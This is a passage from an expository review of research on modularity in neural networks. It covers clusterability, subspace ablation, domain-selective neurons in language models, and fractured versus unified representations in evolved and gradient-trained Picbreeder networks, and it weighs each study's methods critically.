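They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images, then removed 90% of the weights while training continued. They included this pruning because a cost on connections can make evolved networks modular. The images were clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), which they shrank and turned grey. With each network divided into four clusters, the results were:

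| Images | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 89% |
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 42% |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. The digit result depended on the number of clusters. With seven or ten clusters, all ten MNIST networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, but at most two CIFAR-10 networks were. The CIFAR-10 networks had also learned their task badly, which may partly explain their result. Even for clothing, the effect is small. About 47% of the connection strength runs between clusters in the trained networks, compared with 50% in the shuffled ones.

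A larger study, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), replaced this one a year later. It examined six well-known image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each was more clusterable than nearly all of its shuffles. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually was not, unless its training combined pruning with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

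Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separate parts produces more clusters. They put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that each half of the picture had to be processed separately. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of the same digit, but their n-cuts were no lower in absolute terms. The structure of the task therefore has at most a weak effect on the clusters.

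### Why a cluster need not be a module

The graph leaves out much of what determines a network's behaviour. Suppose a neuron turns negative totals into zero and passes on other totals unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the total) by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, doesn't change the network's output. But in the graph, the neuron is now tied much more strongly to the neurons that feed it, and may change cluster. Two networks that compute the same function in the same way can therefore have different n-cuts.

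A control experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* raises a more serious doubt. The researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten were more clusterable than every shuffle. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on images of clothing. Random labels have no subproblems for a module to solve, so these clusters can't reflect the parts of the task. Networks that failed to learn the random labels were seldom more clusterable than their shuffles, so clustering seems to accompany learning, but it may accompany any sort of learning, including memorisation.

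The researchers also silenced the part of a cluster within a single layer. In a clothing network divided into ten clusters, some of these parts were clearly important. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than removing any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Removing many of the other parts had little effect. But a fall in overall accuracy only indicates that a part matters. To show that it has one function, the researchers would have needed to find that removing it impaired some abilities but not others. They acknowledged that their methods gave almost no understanding of what each cluster did.

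Neurons can also be grouped by what they do instead of by their connections, but the groups depend on how their function is measured. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) analysed 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits and grouped the neurons of each layer using eight measures of similarity. Half of the measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and the other half compared how neurons affect the output. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. For instance, two neurons may respond to the same pen stroke while one raises the network's score for "7" and the other lowers its score for "0". The input measures would group these neurons together and the output measures would not, and neither grouping is obviously right.

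Lange and colleagues also found a reason to distrust high modularity scores. Dropout raised *Q*, the measure that Clune and colleagues used for evolved networks, more than any other method they tried. They had expected dropout to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many neurons. But it made neurons within a cluster behave almost identically, probably so that one could replace another that was silenced. The higher score therefore reflected redundancy more than a division of labour. This may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan's group more clusterable. With dropout, all ten clothing networks, all ten digit networks and nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled versions.

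Near-copies of this kind are hardly a kludge, because a designer would also want spares in a network that loses random neurons at every training step.

### Modules that single neurons do not show

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, start from function. They call two functions modular if ablation produces a double dissociation between them, but they allow the ablated part to be something other than a set of neurons. They define three levels:

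- Unit-level modularity requires the two functions to depend on different neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity requires a rotation of activation space after which the functions depend on different coordinates. Both functions may use every neuron, but they use directions at right angles to each other.
- Linear modularity requires only an invertible linear map that separates them. The directions need not be at right angles, but there is a limit on how much more the map may stretch some directions than others.

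Each level includes the one before it, because reordering neurons is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of an invertible map.

A network with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose one function uses a number *a* and another uses *b*, and the neurons' activations are *h*₁ = *a* + *b* and *h*₂ = *a* − *b*. Silencing either neuron damages both functions, so they seem entangled. But *a* varies along the direction in which both activations rise together, and *b* along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. These directions are at right angles, so a rotation separates the functions completely. An experimenter can remove *a* alone by setting the activations to *b* and −*b*.

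Now suppose that *h*₁ = *a* + 0.6*b* and *h*₂ = 0.8*b*. The rest of the network can recover *b* as *h*₂/0.8 and *a* as *h*₁ − 0.75*h*₂. Silencing the first neuron leaves *b* intact, but silencing the second changes the recovered value of *a* to *a* + 0.6*b*. No rotation prevents this mixing, because the directions that carry *a* and *b* are not at right angles. A linear map can still remove *b* without changing *a*, by setting the second neuron to zero and subtracting 0.6*b* from the first.

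Saha and colleagues applied the scheme to recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their state back in each time. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. In 2019, Yang and colleagues had found specialised groups of neurons in such networks when the neurons used softplus, a function that turns negative inputs into values near zero. They found none when the neurons used tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1.

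The new study compared two tasks that have no computation in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues fitted a map for each level so that one set of coordinates was enough to produce the right answers on one task, and another set on the other. Then they ran the network on new trials and set one group of coordinates to zero at every time step. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

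DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop).

The intended drops are the accuracy lost on the task that each ablation targets, and the unintended drops are the accuracy lost on the other task. The index is 0 if the intended and unintended drops are equal, and would be 1 for a perfect dissociation.

| Separation by | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
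| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the neuron row, the researchers ranked neurons by how much more their activity varied in one task than in the other. Optimising the choice of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore fails the ordinary test for modules, which silences neurons, even though it contains two parts that can be damaged largely independently.

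### Could the fitted map create the separation?

An invertible map of a 256-dimensional space has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, so fitting one might produce an apparent separation in almost anything. The researchers tested this on ten tanh networks that received both motion and colour signals and had to judge the one indicated by a cue. The fitted maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers scored 0.010.

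The method also failed to separate tasks that rely on the same computation, as it should. Comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay require the same comparison. For this pair of tasks, the best score from any linear map was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For another pair with the same core computation, the best scores were 0.048 and 0.002. The maps therefore do not produce double dissociations for every pair of tasks. The low scores aren't evidence of clumsiness either, since it is sensible for tasks that need the same computation to share it.

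The pattern is more reliable than the exact scores. The fitting procedure kept whichever version of a map best separated the tasks on a preliminary measure, and the 0.47 for tanh networks is the best result from all the linear settings the researchers tried. Each linear map also started from a fitted rotation, and the selection rule favoured keeping that rotation if nothing better turned up. The procedure therefore gives linear maps, which are more flexible, some advantage over rotations.

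The motion and colour networks also show how much separation a score represents. Their accuracy was 87.2% on both judgements. Removing the motion part reduced motion accuracy to 50.8%, about the level of guessing, but left colour accuracy at 83.6%. Removing the colour part reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and left motion accuracy at 84.6%. These averages give an index of 0.28, which is high for a task with two possible answers, because accuracy can't fall much below 50%. But removing everything outside the two separable parts reduced both accuracies to about 72%, so both functions also needed the rest of the network.

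All of these results come from ablation. According to the paper's abstract, content and style in image models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the experiments on those models used retrieval instead. The researchers fitted a map to the model's activations and checked which other examples lay closest to a given one in each set of coordinates.

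Swin-Base, an image transformer, was tested on pictures that combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles. With an invertible map, a picture's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style coordinates as in the content coordinates. The ratio was about 7 with a rotation and about 1.1 with a selection of neurons. Random labels gave ratios near 1, so the map was not creating the distinction between content and style here either. In the ResNet family of image networks, the separation was very weak with every map. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, an invertible map separated the coordinates for grammatical form from those for meaning well, while selecting neurons did not separate them at all.

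Retrieval shows that two kinds of information have different places in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses them separately, because nobody removed the style coordinates and checked whether the model still recognised the object. Saha and colleagues describe such a test as a natural next step.

### Decodable is not the same as separable

Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. This is a much weaker condition than separability, which requires that one can remove the part of the network that carries a property or function and leave the rest working.

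A probe can recognize biology questions by combining many weak signals, even if the network has no separate group of biology neurons to remove. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is more active for biology questions than for law questions by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the neurons vary independently. A probe that used one neuron would identify the subject correctly about 52% of the time. If the activity of all 1,000 neurons were added together, the difference between subjects would be √1,000 × 0.1, or about 3.2, standard deviations of the sum. A probe that used this sum would be right about 94% of the time.

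Decoding can also mislead when it finds a single clear direction. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each signal. The motion direction accounted for 77% of the variation in its signal and the colour direction for 76%, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks used a larger set of directions, and the dissociation was nearly at full strength only when each part had about 15 dimensions.

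Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found the same gap in language models. They studied three models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with 939,008 neurons in total. A probe could identify which of four subject areas a question came from (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, or elementary science) with more than 85% accuracy. To look for specialised neurons, they divided each neuron's average activity in each area by its total over all four, so a neuron with no preference would have a share of 25% in each. No neuron had a share above 60%, and 99% had no share above 39%.

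They then silenced the 2% of neurons with the largest shares for a subject and subtracted the effect of silencing a random 2%. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on the neurons' own subject, depending on the model, and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the others. The drop on the neurons' own subject was at most 2.4 times as large as the drop on the others, so the neurons are only slightly specialized, far short of a double dissociation.

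### Languages and code do separate

The results were different when Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for one of these domains. Silencing the top 2% of neurons for one domain raised the model's error on it by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, in order of size. A nat is a logarithmic unit of prediction error. An increase of 1.82 nats means the model typically gives the correct next word fragment about a sixth of its former probability, and an increase of 3.37 means about a twenty-ninth. The average effect on the other three domains was close to zero.

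The most extreme case was Chinese in the largest model, Mistral-7B. Silencing its Chinese neurons raised the error by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 nats on English. An increase of 8.58 nats ruins the model's Chinese.

However, some of the neurons most active on code evidently also contribute to mathematics, so the *code* label is too narrow. The researchers tested the damaged models on 150 mathematical word problems written in English. Compared with silencing random neurons, silencing the *code* neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points. Silencing the English neurons lowered it by 13 points in one model and had little effect in the other two. Removing the *code* neurons to eliminate programming ability would therefore also damage arithmetic.

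Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and Python code share few word fragments, so training on one adjusts parameters that the other hardly uses. Biology and physics questions use much the same English, so training on either adjusts the same parameters. The researchers conclude that separate sets of neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures of data, and evidence from larger models conflicts with the "only where" part of the claim.

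### Kinds of reasoning within one language

That evidence comes from Han and colleagues. Almost all of their tasks outside formal reasoning are in ordinary English, so their four domains are not divided by language as Chinese and Python are.

Han's team chose neurons by their contribution to an answer, not by their activity. Each problem has a twin with a small change that makes a different answer correct, such as "the keys" and "the key" before a choice between "are" and "is". A neuron's score is

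(activity on the original − activity on the twin) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the twins and its response influences the answer. The top 0.1% for each task came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

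The researchers compared these sets using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone approximately recovered the four domains. The ablations replaced these neurons' activity with the activity they would have on the twin of the test problem. This lowered performance by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 across domains.

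The averages conceal large differences between domains:

| Domain | Overlap within / across | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on tasks outside it | Drop when neurons from other domains are replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

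Language comes close to a textbook double dissociation from the reasoning domains, but social reasoning does not. Replacing the neurons for social reasoning lowers its score by 7.9 points, while replacing those for other domains lowers it by 3.7, and the difference is not statistically significant.

The drops also look large because of how the researchers intervened. Giving a neuron the twin's activity adds evidence for the wrong answer, while setting it to zero only removes the neuron's own evidence. In one 32-billion-parameter model, replacement lowered the formal reasoning score by 32.9 points, but zeroing the same neurons lowered it by 6.2. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 3.7 points. Under both methods, damage was greater within domains than across them. But the smaller figures are a better guide to what would happen if a developer deleted the neurons.

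Tasks in the same domain also have similar prompts, which could inflate their neuron overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format, and the social tasks mention people and feelings. The researchers therefore compared neuron overlap with measures of how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. Grouping tasks by neuron overlap matched the four domains with a score of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance), against 0.39 for the best measure of prompt similarity. Overlap remained higher within domains after controlling for prompt similarity, though the effect was smaller. In GPT-2, a small model that fails the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Prompt similarity therefore explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it.

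### How far the two studies can be reconciled

Armstrong's subjects include medicine and law, and questions in both require the model to read a passage, recall facts and choose between answers. Han's domains include tasks that require different operations, such as adding two numbers and guessing how somebody feels. If networks separate operations instead of topics, Armstrong's subjects should look mixed and Han's domains should look distinct. The result for code and mathematics fits this reading. Code neurons mattered for word problems, and in the larger models, code and arithmetic tasks shared many more important neurons than tasks from different domains did.

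The methods for choosing neurons would also give different results on the same model. Suppose a neuron is equally active, on average, on questions from all four subjects, but whether its activity is high or low determines the answer to an addition problem. Its share is 25% for every subject, so a search by average activity would miss it, whereas Han's method would rank it near the top for addition. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss neurons that a gradient-based method would find. A model without subject-selective neurons could therefore still have separable functions, as the tanh networks did without specialised neurons.

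Overlap also means something different in the two studies. Armstrong's selection rule keeps overlap low. A neuron's shares add up to 100%, so a neuron with an unusually high share for one domain is unlikely to have a high share for another. The neuron sets for different languages had a Jaccard index of at most 0.3%, but the sets for most pairs of subjects overlapped by less than 0.2%, and silencing those did not separate the subjects. Two random sets, each containing 2% of the neurons, would overlap by about 1%, more than either kind of set did. The case for separate language neurons therefore depends entirely on the ablations. Han and colleagues chose the neurons for each task independently, so their overlaps could have been anywhere from 0% to 100% and are informative in themselves.

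Model size is the hardest difference to assess. Armstrong's largest model has 7 billion parameters and Han's smallest has 24 billion. In Armstrong's study, damage to a chosen language increased with model size, and GPT-2 lacked the finer divisions that Han's large models had. Both results suggest that separation grows with size or ability. But Armstrong's three models come from three different developers, so their training data and design also differ, and GPT-2 is both smaller and far less able than any of Han's models. A much better test would apply Han's method to Armstrong's subjects, and Armstrong's method to Han's tasks, within one family of models. Qwen2.5 would be suitable, since the two studies already used its models with 1.5, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

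Until somebody does this, the differences in domain and method seem enough to explain most of the conflict. Neither study supports the view that a language model has no specialized parts. But the claim that separate neurons form *only* where the training text divides into different vocabularies is probably too strong.

### What an overlap of 12.9% means

The 12.9% overlap within domains is more than four times the overlap across domains, but it is low for tasks that supposedly belong to one module. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share about 23% of their members, so more than three-quarters of the most important neurons for one task are missing from the top set for a typical task in the same domain. A domain in these models consists of partly overlapping sets of neurons, and nothing in the data resembles a single "physical reasoning unit" that handles every physical problem.

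The overlap across domains is also higher than the index suggests. An index of 3.0% means that two sets share about 6% of their neurons, whereas random sets of this size would share only 0.1%. Some of the excess arises because important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, but that could hardly explain a sixtyfold difference, so some neurons probably help with many kinds of task.

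The sharing of neurons between tasks is more obvious in larger sets. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.4. Chance alone would give only about 2.6% overlap between sets of this size. Han and colleagues tested the effects of replacing these larger sets in only one model, where performance fell by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. The specialised neurons are thus a small group at the top of the ranking, with many less specialised ones below them. The motion and colour networks were similar, with two separable parts and a remainder that both judgements needed.

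The low overlap within domains may arise because the tasks need different operations. The formal domain contains syllogisms, sorting and multiplication, and Han's team found that problems of the same type, such as sums in digits and sums in words, do use the same neurons. Alternatively, the models may have several mechanisms for the same operation. The overlap figures don't show which explanation is right, because they only record which neurons are most important at the last position of the prompt. They leave out attention heads and any shared processing earlier in the prompt. An experimenter could test the two explanations by taking two tasks that need the same operation and ablating the neurons they share separately from those they don't. If ablating the shared neurons caused most of the damage to both tasks, the models would have one mechanism with different inputs and outputs attached.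 If each task depended mainly on its own neurons, that would be evidence of duplicated mechanisms.

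## Do evolved and gradient-trained networks differ inside when their output is the same?

It is hard to say whether a language model's overlapping sets of neurons are clumsy or necessary for its task, because nobody has a tidy version of the model to compare it with. Tidy versions do exist for a few very small networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent. In each pair, the evolved network was much tidier.

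### Breeding pictures

Each of these networks draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it will ever receive. This can't be done for a language model. Each neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture in the same way, so a researcher can see everything the neuron does.

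The neurons apply different functions to their inputs. A sine produces repeating stripes, and the bell-shaped curve 2e<sup>−*x*²</sup> − 1 has the same value at *x* and −*x* (about 0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5). A neuron that applies this curve to the horizontal coordinate therefore produces a pattern whose left half mirrors its right half. Any later neuron that gets its horizontal information only from such neurons also produces a symmetric pattern.

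The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, each generated by a neural network. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then mutated the parents' networks, recombining them if there were several, to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. The site's algorithm, NEAT, began with very small networks and occasionally added a neuron or a connection. The site set no target, so someone breeding pictures of eggs who noticed one that looked like a teapot could start breeding teapots instead. Users found thousands of interesting pictures this way, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

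An evolved network is connected irregularly, and a connection may skip several stages. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network random weights and trained it with SGD, all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the skull. They therefore rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network, adding neurons that carry a value unchanged to the layer where it is used. The layered network performs exactly the same calculation, but each neuron can now receive a connection from every neuron in the previous layer. The evolved solution leaves most of these possible connections unused.

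Kumar and colleagues then gave this layered network new random weights and trained it to copy the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the copy looked identical to the original. Each step used all the pixels, so this was gradient descent without SGD's random sampling. The training minimised only the squared colour error and did not reward simple or economical wiring.

### The same skull from different neurons

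In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron pictures, because many neurons pass on earlier pictures unchanged. The trained copy contains far more, few of which resemble a skull. Many are fine, irregular patterns, and the left and right sides do not match until the output layer.

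The networks also respond differently when their weights change. In a weight sweep, the experimenter varies one weight, keeps the others fixed and redraws the picture at each value. One weight in the evolved skull network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, sweeps distort the skull and almost always break its symmetry. Likewise, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained one that change the apple's size also alter its stem. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and released all the other sweeps too.

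A simpler picture shows how two networks can produce exactly the same image yet respond so differently when a parameter changes. Suppose the picture has eyes at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. One network calculates *x*² and draws an eye wherever the result is close to 0.25. The other has separate neurons for the left and right eyes. Raising 0.25 to 0.36 in the first network moves both eyes outwards, to 0.6 and −0.6. Changing one weight in the second moves only one eye, which makes the face lopsided.

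Kumar and colleagues call a representation "fractured" if it splits a single idea into disconnected pieces, as the network with separate eyes does. They call it "entangled" if features that should be independent affect each other, as the size and stem of the trained apple do. A representation with both flaws is a fractured entangled representation. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which expresses each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. Fracture is a form of redundancy, but the pieces need not be exact copies and may do the same job in different ways.

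The network trained to draw the skull is an unusually clear example of a kludge, because a better arrangement is known that fits into the same layers and produces the same picture. However, the images of its neurons can't reveal whether any part is a patch or a vestige, because that depends on what the part did earlier in training.

### The goal may matter more than the optimiser

Here evolution produced the clean network and gradient descent the messy one, the reverse of what the comparison with giraffes and trypanosomes would suggest. But evolution does not reliably produce clean networks. In an experiment cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley (2011, *On the deleterious effects of a priori objectives on evolution and representation*) used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had significantly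 more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks.

Extra neurons are only weak evidence of fracture, since a large network can be well organised. But the bloat appeared without gradient descent, so the choice of optimiser probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the skulls. Kumar and colleagues say that fracture is unlikely to be unique to SGD, and suspect that it arises whenever a search directly optimises for one fixed objective.

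They also think the order of discovery matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, followed by something like a face and later a skull. Each later change acted on a network that was already symmetric. Gradient descent improved the whole picture at once and found separate ways to draw the two sides. Once both sides were right, merging these separate ways would not have reduced the error, so training did not favor merging them.

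Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem because they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model may need arithmetic for calculus before it has learned a good general method for arithmetic, so it may develop a makeshift method that it uses only for calculus. This is speculation, but it is a plausible way for a model to end up with duplicated mechanisms.

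Other features of Picbreeder could also explain its clean networks. NEAT starts with small networks, so early discoveries have to work with very few parts. The users' changing interests resemble the changing goals that made Kashtan and Alon's simulated networks modular, since a face and a skull have many features in common. Training a single network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, one after another, could isolate the effect of the order of learning. If symmetric neurons appeared and persisted, that order would be enough to produce them without breeders or mutations.

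### Is the comparison fair?

Kumar and colleagues examined only three pictures in detail, and all three came from evolved networks. An evolved network happened to draw the skull, and people kept it because they liked it. Gradient descent then had to reproduce it exactly, including small irregularities that the original network produces naturally. When Woolley and Stanley's experiment required evolution to reproduce a given picture, evolution did worse too.

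People's taste also favoured the evolved networks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people are drawn to symmetry and other regularities, which may have led users to choose symmetric pictures early on. Users never saw the neurons, but they did see how mutations changed each picture. A network whose mutations usually ruined the picture would have given them little worth keeping, and would probably have left fewer descendants. Breeding therefore selected indirectly for networks that tolerate changes much like those made in a weight sweep, whereas nothing in gradient descent selected for networks that tolerate large changes to single weights. The sweeps show a real difference in how easily the networks can be modified, but they test the evolved network on something its ancestors had been selected for.

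The training task also did little to push gradient descent towards general rules. Training covered every pixel of the image, and the network never had to draw anything else, so treating the left and right sides separately did not increase its error. A language model constantly has to process sentences that were not in its training data, and a method that works only for memorised cases will fail on many of them. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a great many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, though they think it might also just become more fractured while its error falls.

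Modern networks rarely use some of these neurons' functions, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU, a common function that turns negative values into zero. The results were still disorderly. In the ReLU network that produces the skull, neurons show recognisable skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancel out in the network's output.

The hardest objection to answer concerns the choice of basis, meaning the set of directions along which one reads a layer's activity. In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, functions that looked inseparable neuron by neuron came apart along other directions. The trained skull might likewise be well organised in directions that no single neuron represents. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of ruling this out:

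- They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. The resulting pictures were slightly more orderly than those of the single neurons, but nowhere near as clean as the evolved network's.
- They replaced the sweeps of single weights with sweeps of a whole column of weights in a random direction. The evolved network still gave meaningful variations, and the trained one still gave distortions.

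Random directions show what a typical direction does, but if only a few directions separate the functions, a random one will almost never line up with them. The two tests therefore make hidden order in the trained network less likely, but they do not rule out a basis that separates its functions. They do show that the evolved network is orderly in far more directions. Fitting maps to separate the eyes from the mouth, as Saha and colleagues did for pairs of tasks, would be a stronger test.

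In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues that training on prediction error alone does not favour an internal coordinate system in which each mechanism can be edited separately, because many coordinate systems are compatible with the same outputs. The argument is theoretical and Thomas leaves experiments to future work, so the paper does not establish how often the problem occurs.

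### Can gradient descent find the clean version?

Later experiments have reproduced the disorder and partly removed it while still using gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the same three Picbreeder images. They kept the evolved wiring in its layered form, replaced the other weights with random ones and retrained the networks. Many neurons became symmetric, though the result was fragile and less clean than the original. So gradient descent can find some of the order when someone supplies the right wiring.

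Do and colleagues also started from a fully connected network and pruned it. Their method pairs each neuron with the most similar one in its layer, removes one of the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and then continues training. Two rounds reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons had clearer shapes and consistent left-right symmetry. Other pruning methods that left a similar number of weights did not produce this order, so smaller size alone does not explain it.

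The symmetry may have developed because the smaller network had to use its remaining neurons for both sides, so it does not show that the network had been clean all along underneath its duplicates. The method can remove neurons that are far from being copies, because its similarity threshold was one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. In a layer of 20 neurons, that is 0.05 on a scale where identical patterns score 1. The first round left 1,404 weights, about a quarter of the total, which is roughly what halving every layer would leave. Training also continued after each round, so the remaining weights could still change.

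The improvement was also very sensitive to depth. With 12 layers, the pruned skull network was fairly orderly, but with 11 or 13 it was fractured again. Do and colleagues argue that this happens because the number of messy solutions grows faster than the number of clean ones as a network gets larger. The general idea is plausible, but the mathematics is less convincing. They claim that nearly every solution should be clean at the ideal size, yet for a task with three parts their formula gives a clean share of no more than 0.26%.

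The pictures of the neurons are better evidence than the paper's numerical score for cleanness, which is also ambiguous. The main text describes the score as a count of the weights that can be changed while the object stays recognisable to a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text). But the question in the model's prompt is whether the picture has changed meaningfully, so it is unclear which answer should count as a success.

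The same study addresses two of the objections to the original comparison. Pruning also gave fairly orderly neurons for images from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat, so the effect does not depend on targets drawn by evolved networks. Pruning worked only partly for a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and less well for a butterfly against a natural background. Do and colleagues also trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, using an extra input to select the picture. The network remained fractured even after pruning. Having several tasks that share a symmetry was not enough to unify them in this network, though three pictures are far too few to show what would happen with millions.

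Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the wiring alone and changed the training objective. Two of the paper's four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original comparison. They first confirmed that ordinary training gives a fractured butterfly. Then they added a second network that compresses each neuron's picture into just two numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The drawing network was trained to minimise

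picture error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ was 0.1 after a gradual start. A neuron with a simple, regular pattern is easier to reconstruct, so the second term favours such patterns. Sheppard and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activity before compressing it, so that the drawing network could not reduce the penalty simply by making its activity weaker. They also trained the second network only on the quarter of each neuron's pixels that it reconstructed best, to keep it from adapting to the irregular ones.

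The successful networks had noticeably more symmetric neurons, but success depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also contained many near-identical neurons, so making each neuron regular did not ensure that the network represented each feature only once. The same kind of penalty also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. With the best version of the penalty, the transformer needed about a twelfth as much training before it could solve unseen problems.

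In 2025, Kumar and colleagues suggested that clean representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard and colleagues now think that adding a suitable penalty to ordinary training may be enough. Their result fits the experiments on connection costs, in which networks became modular once the objective rewarded modularity. Gradient descent can find clean solutions, but an objective that measures only error does little to favor them.

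The role of human taste is still unclear. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the parents instead of people. The models' pictures differed from those people had bred. The study's goal was to recreate the original site's conditions, not to match the quality of its networks' representations. Comparing the neurons of model-bred and human-bred networks would help to show whether open-ended breeding is enough to produce good representations or whether it matters who chooses the parents.

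### From the skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues used the skull as an analogy for a large model that might give excellent answers even though its knowledge is fragmented. Their evidence from large models is mostly uneven behaviour in systems that are now old. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese, also in all three trials. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

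In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. It drew a man's hand with an extra thumb when asked, but failed to do the same for an ape. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the model had separate procedures for cases that should share one. This is possible, but the cases also differ in other ways. Replacing single words can make a sentence ungrammatical, for instance, so the model's tendency to produce grammatical text may have overridden an instruction it could otherwise follow. Direct evidence requires examining the internals of models, and some studies have found collections of narrow rules in networks that play Othello or do arithmetic.

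Uneven behaviour is also a poor test of fracture because Kumar and colleagues treat its absence as inconclusive. If GPT-3's mistake suggests fracture, GPT-4's correct answer should be at least slight evidence against it. They reply that GPT-4 may have unified its arithmetic or may just have learned enough separate cases to hide the gaps. The skull example shows that the second explanation is possible, but allowing it means that no amount of good behaviour could refute the hypothesis.

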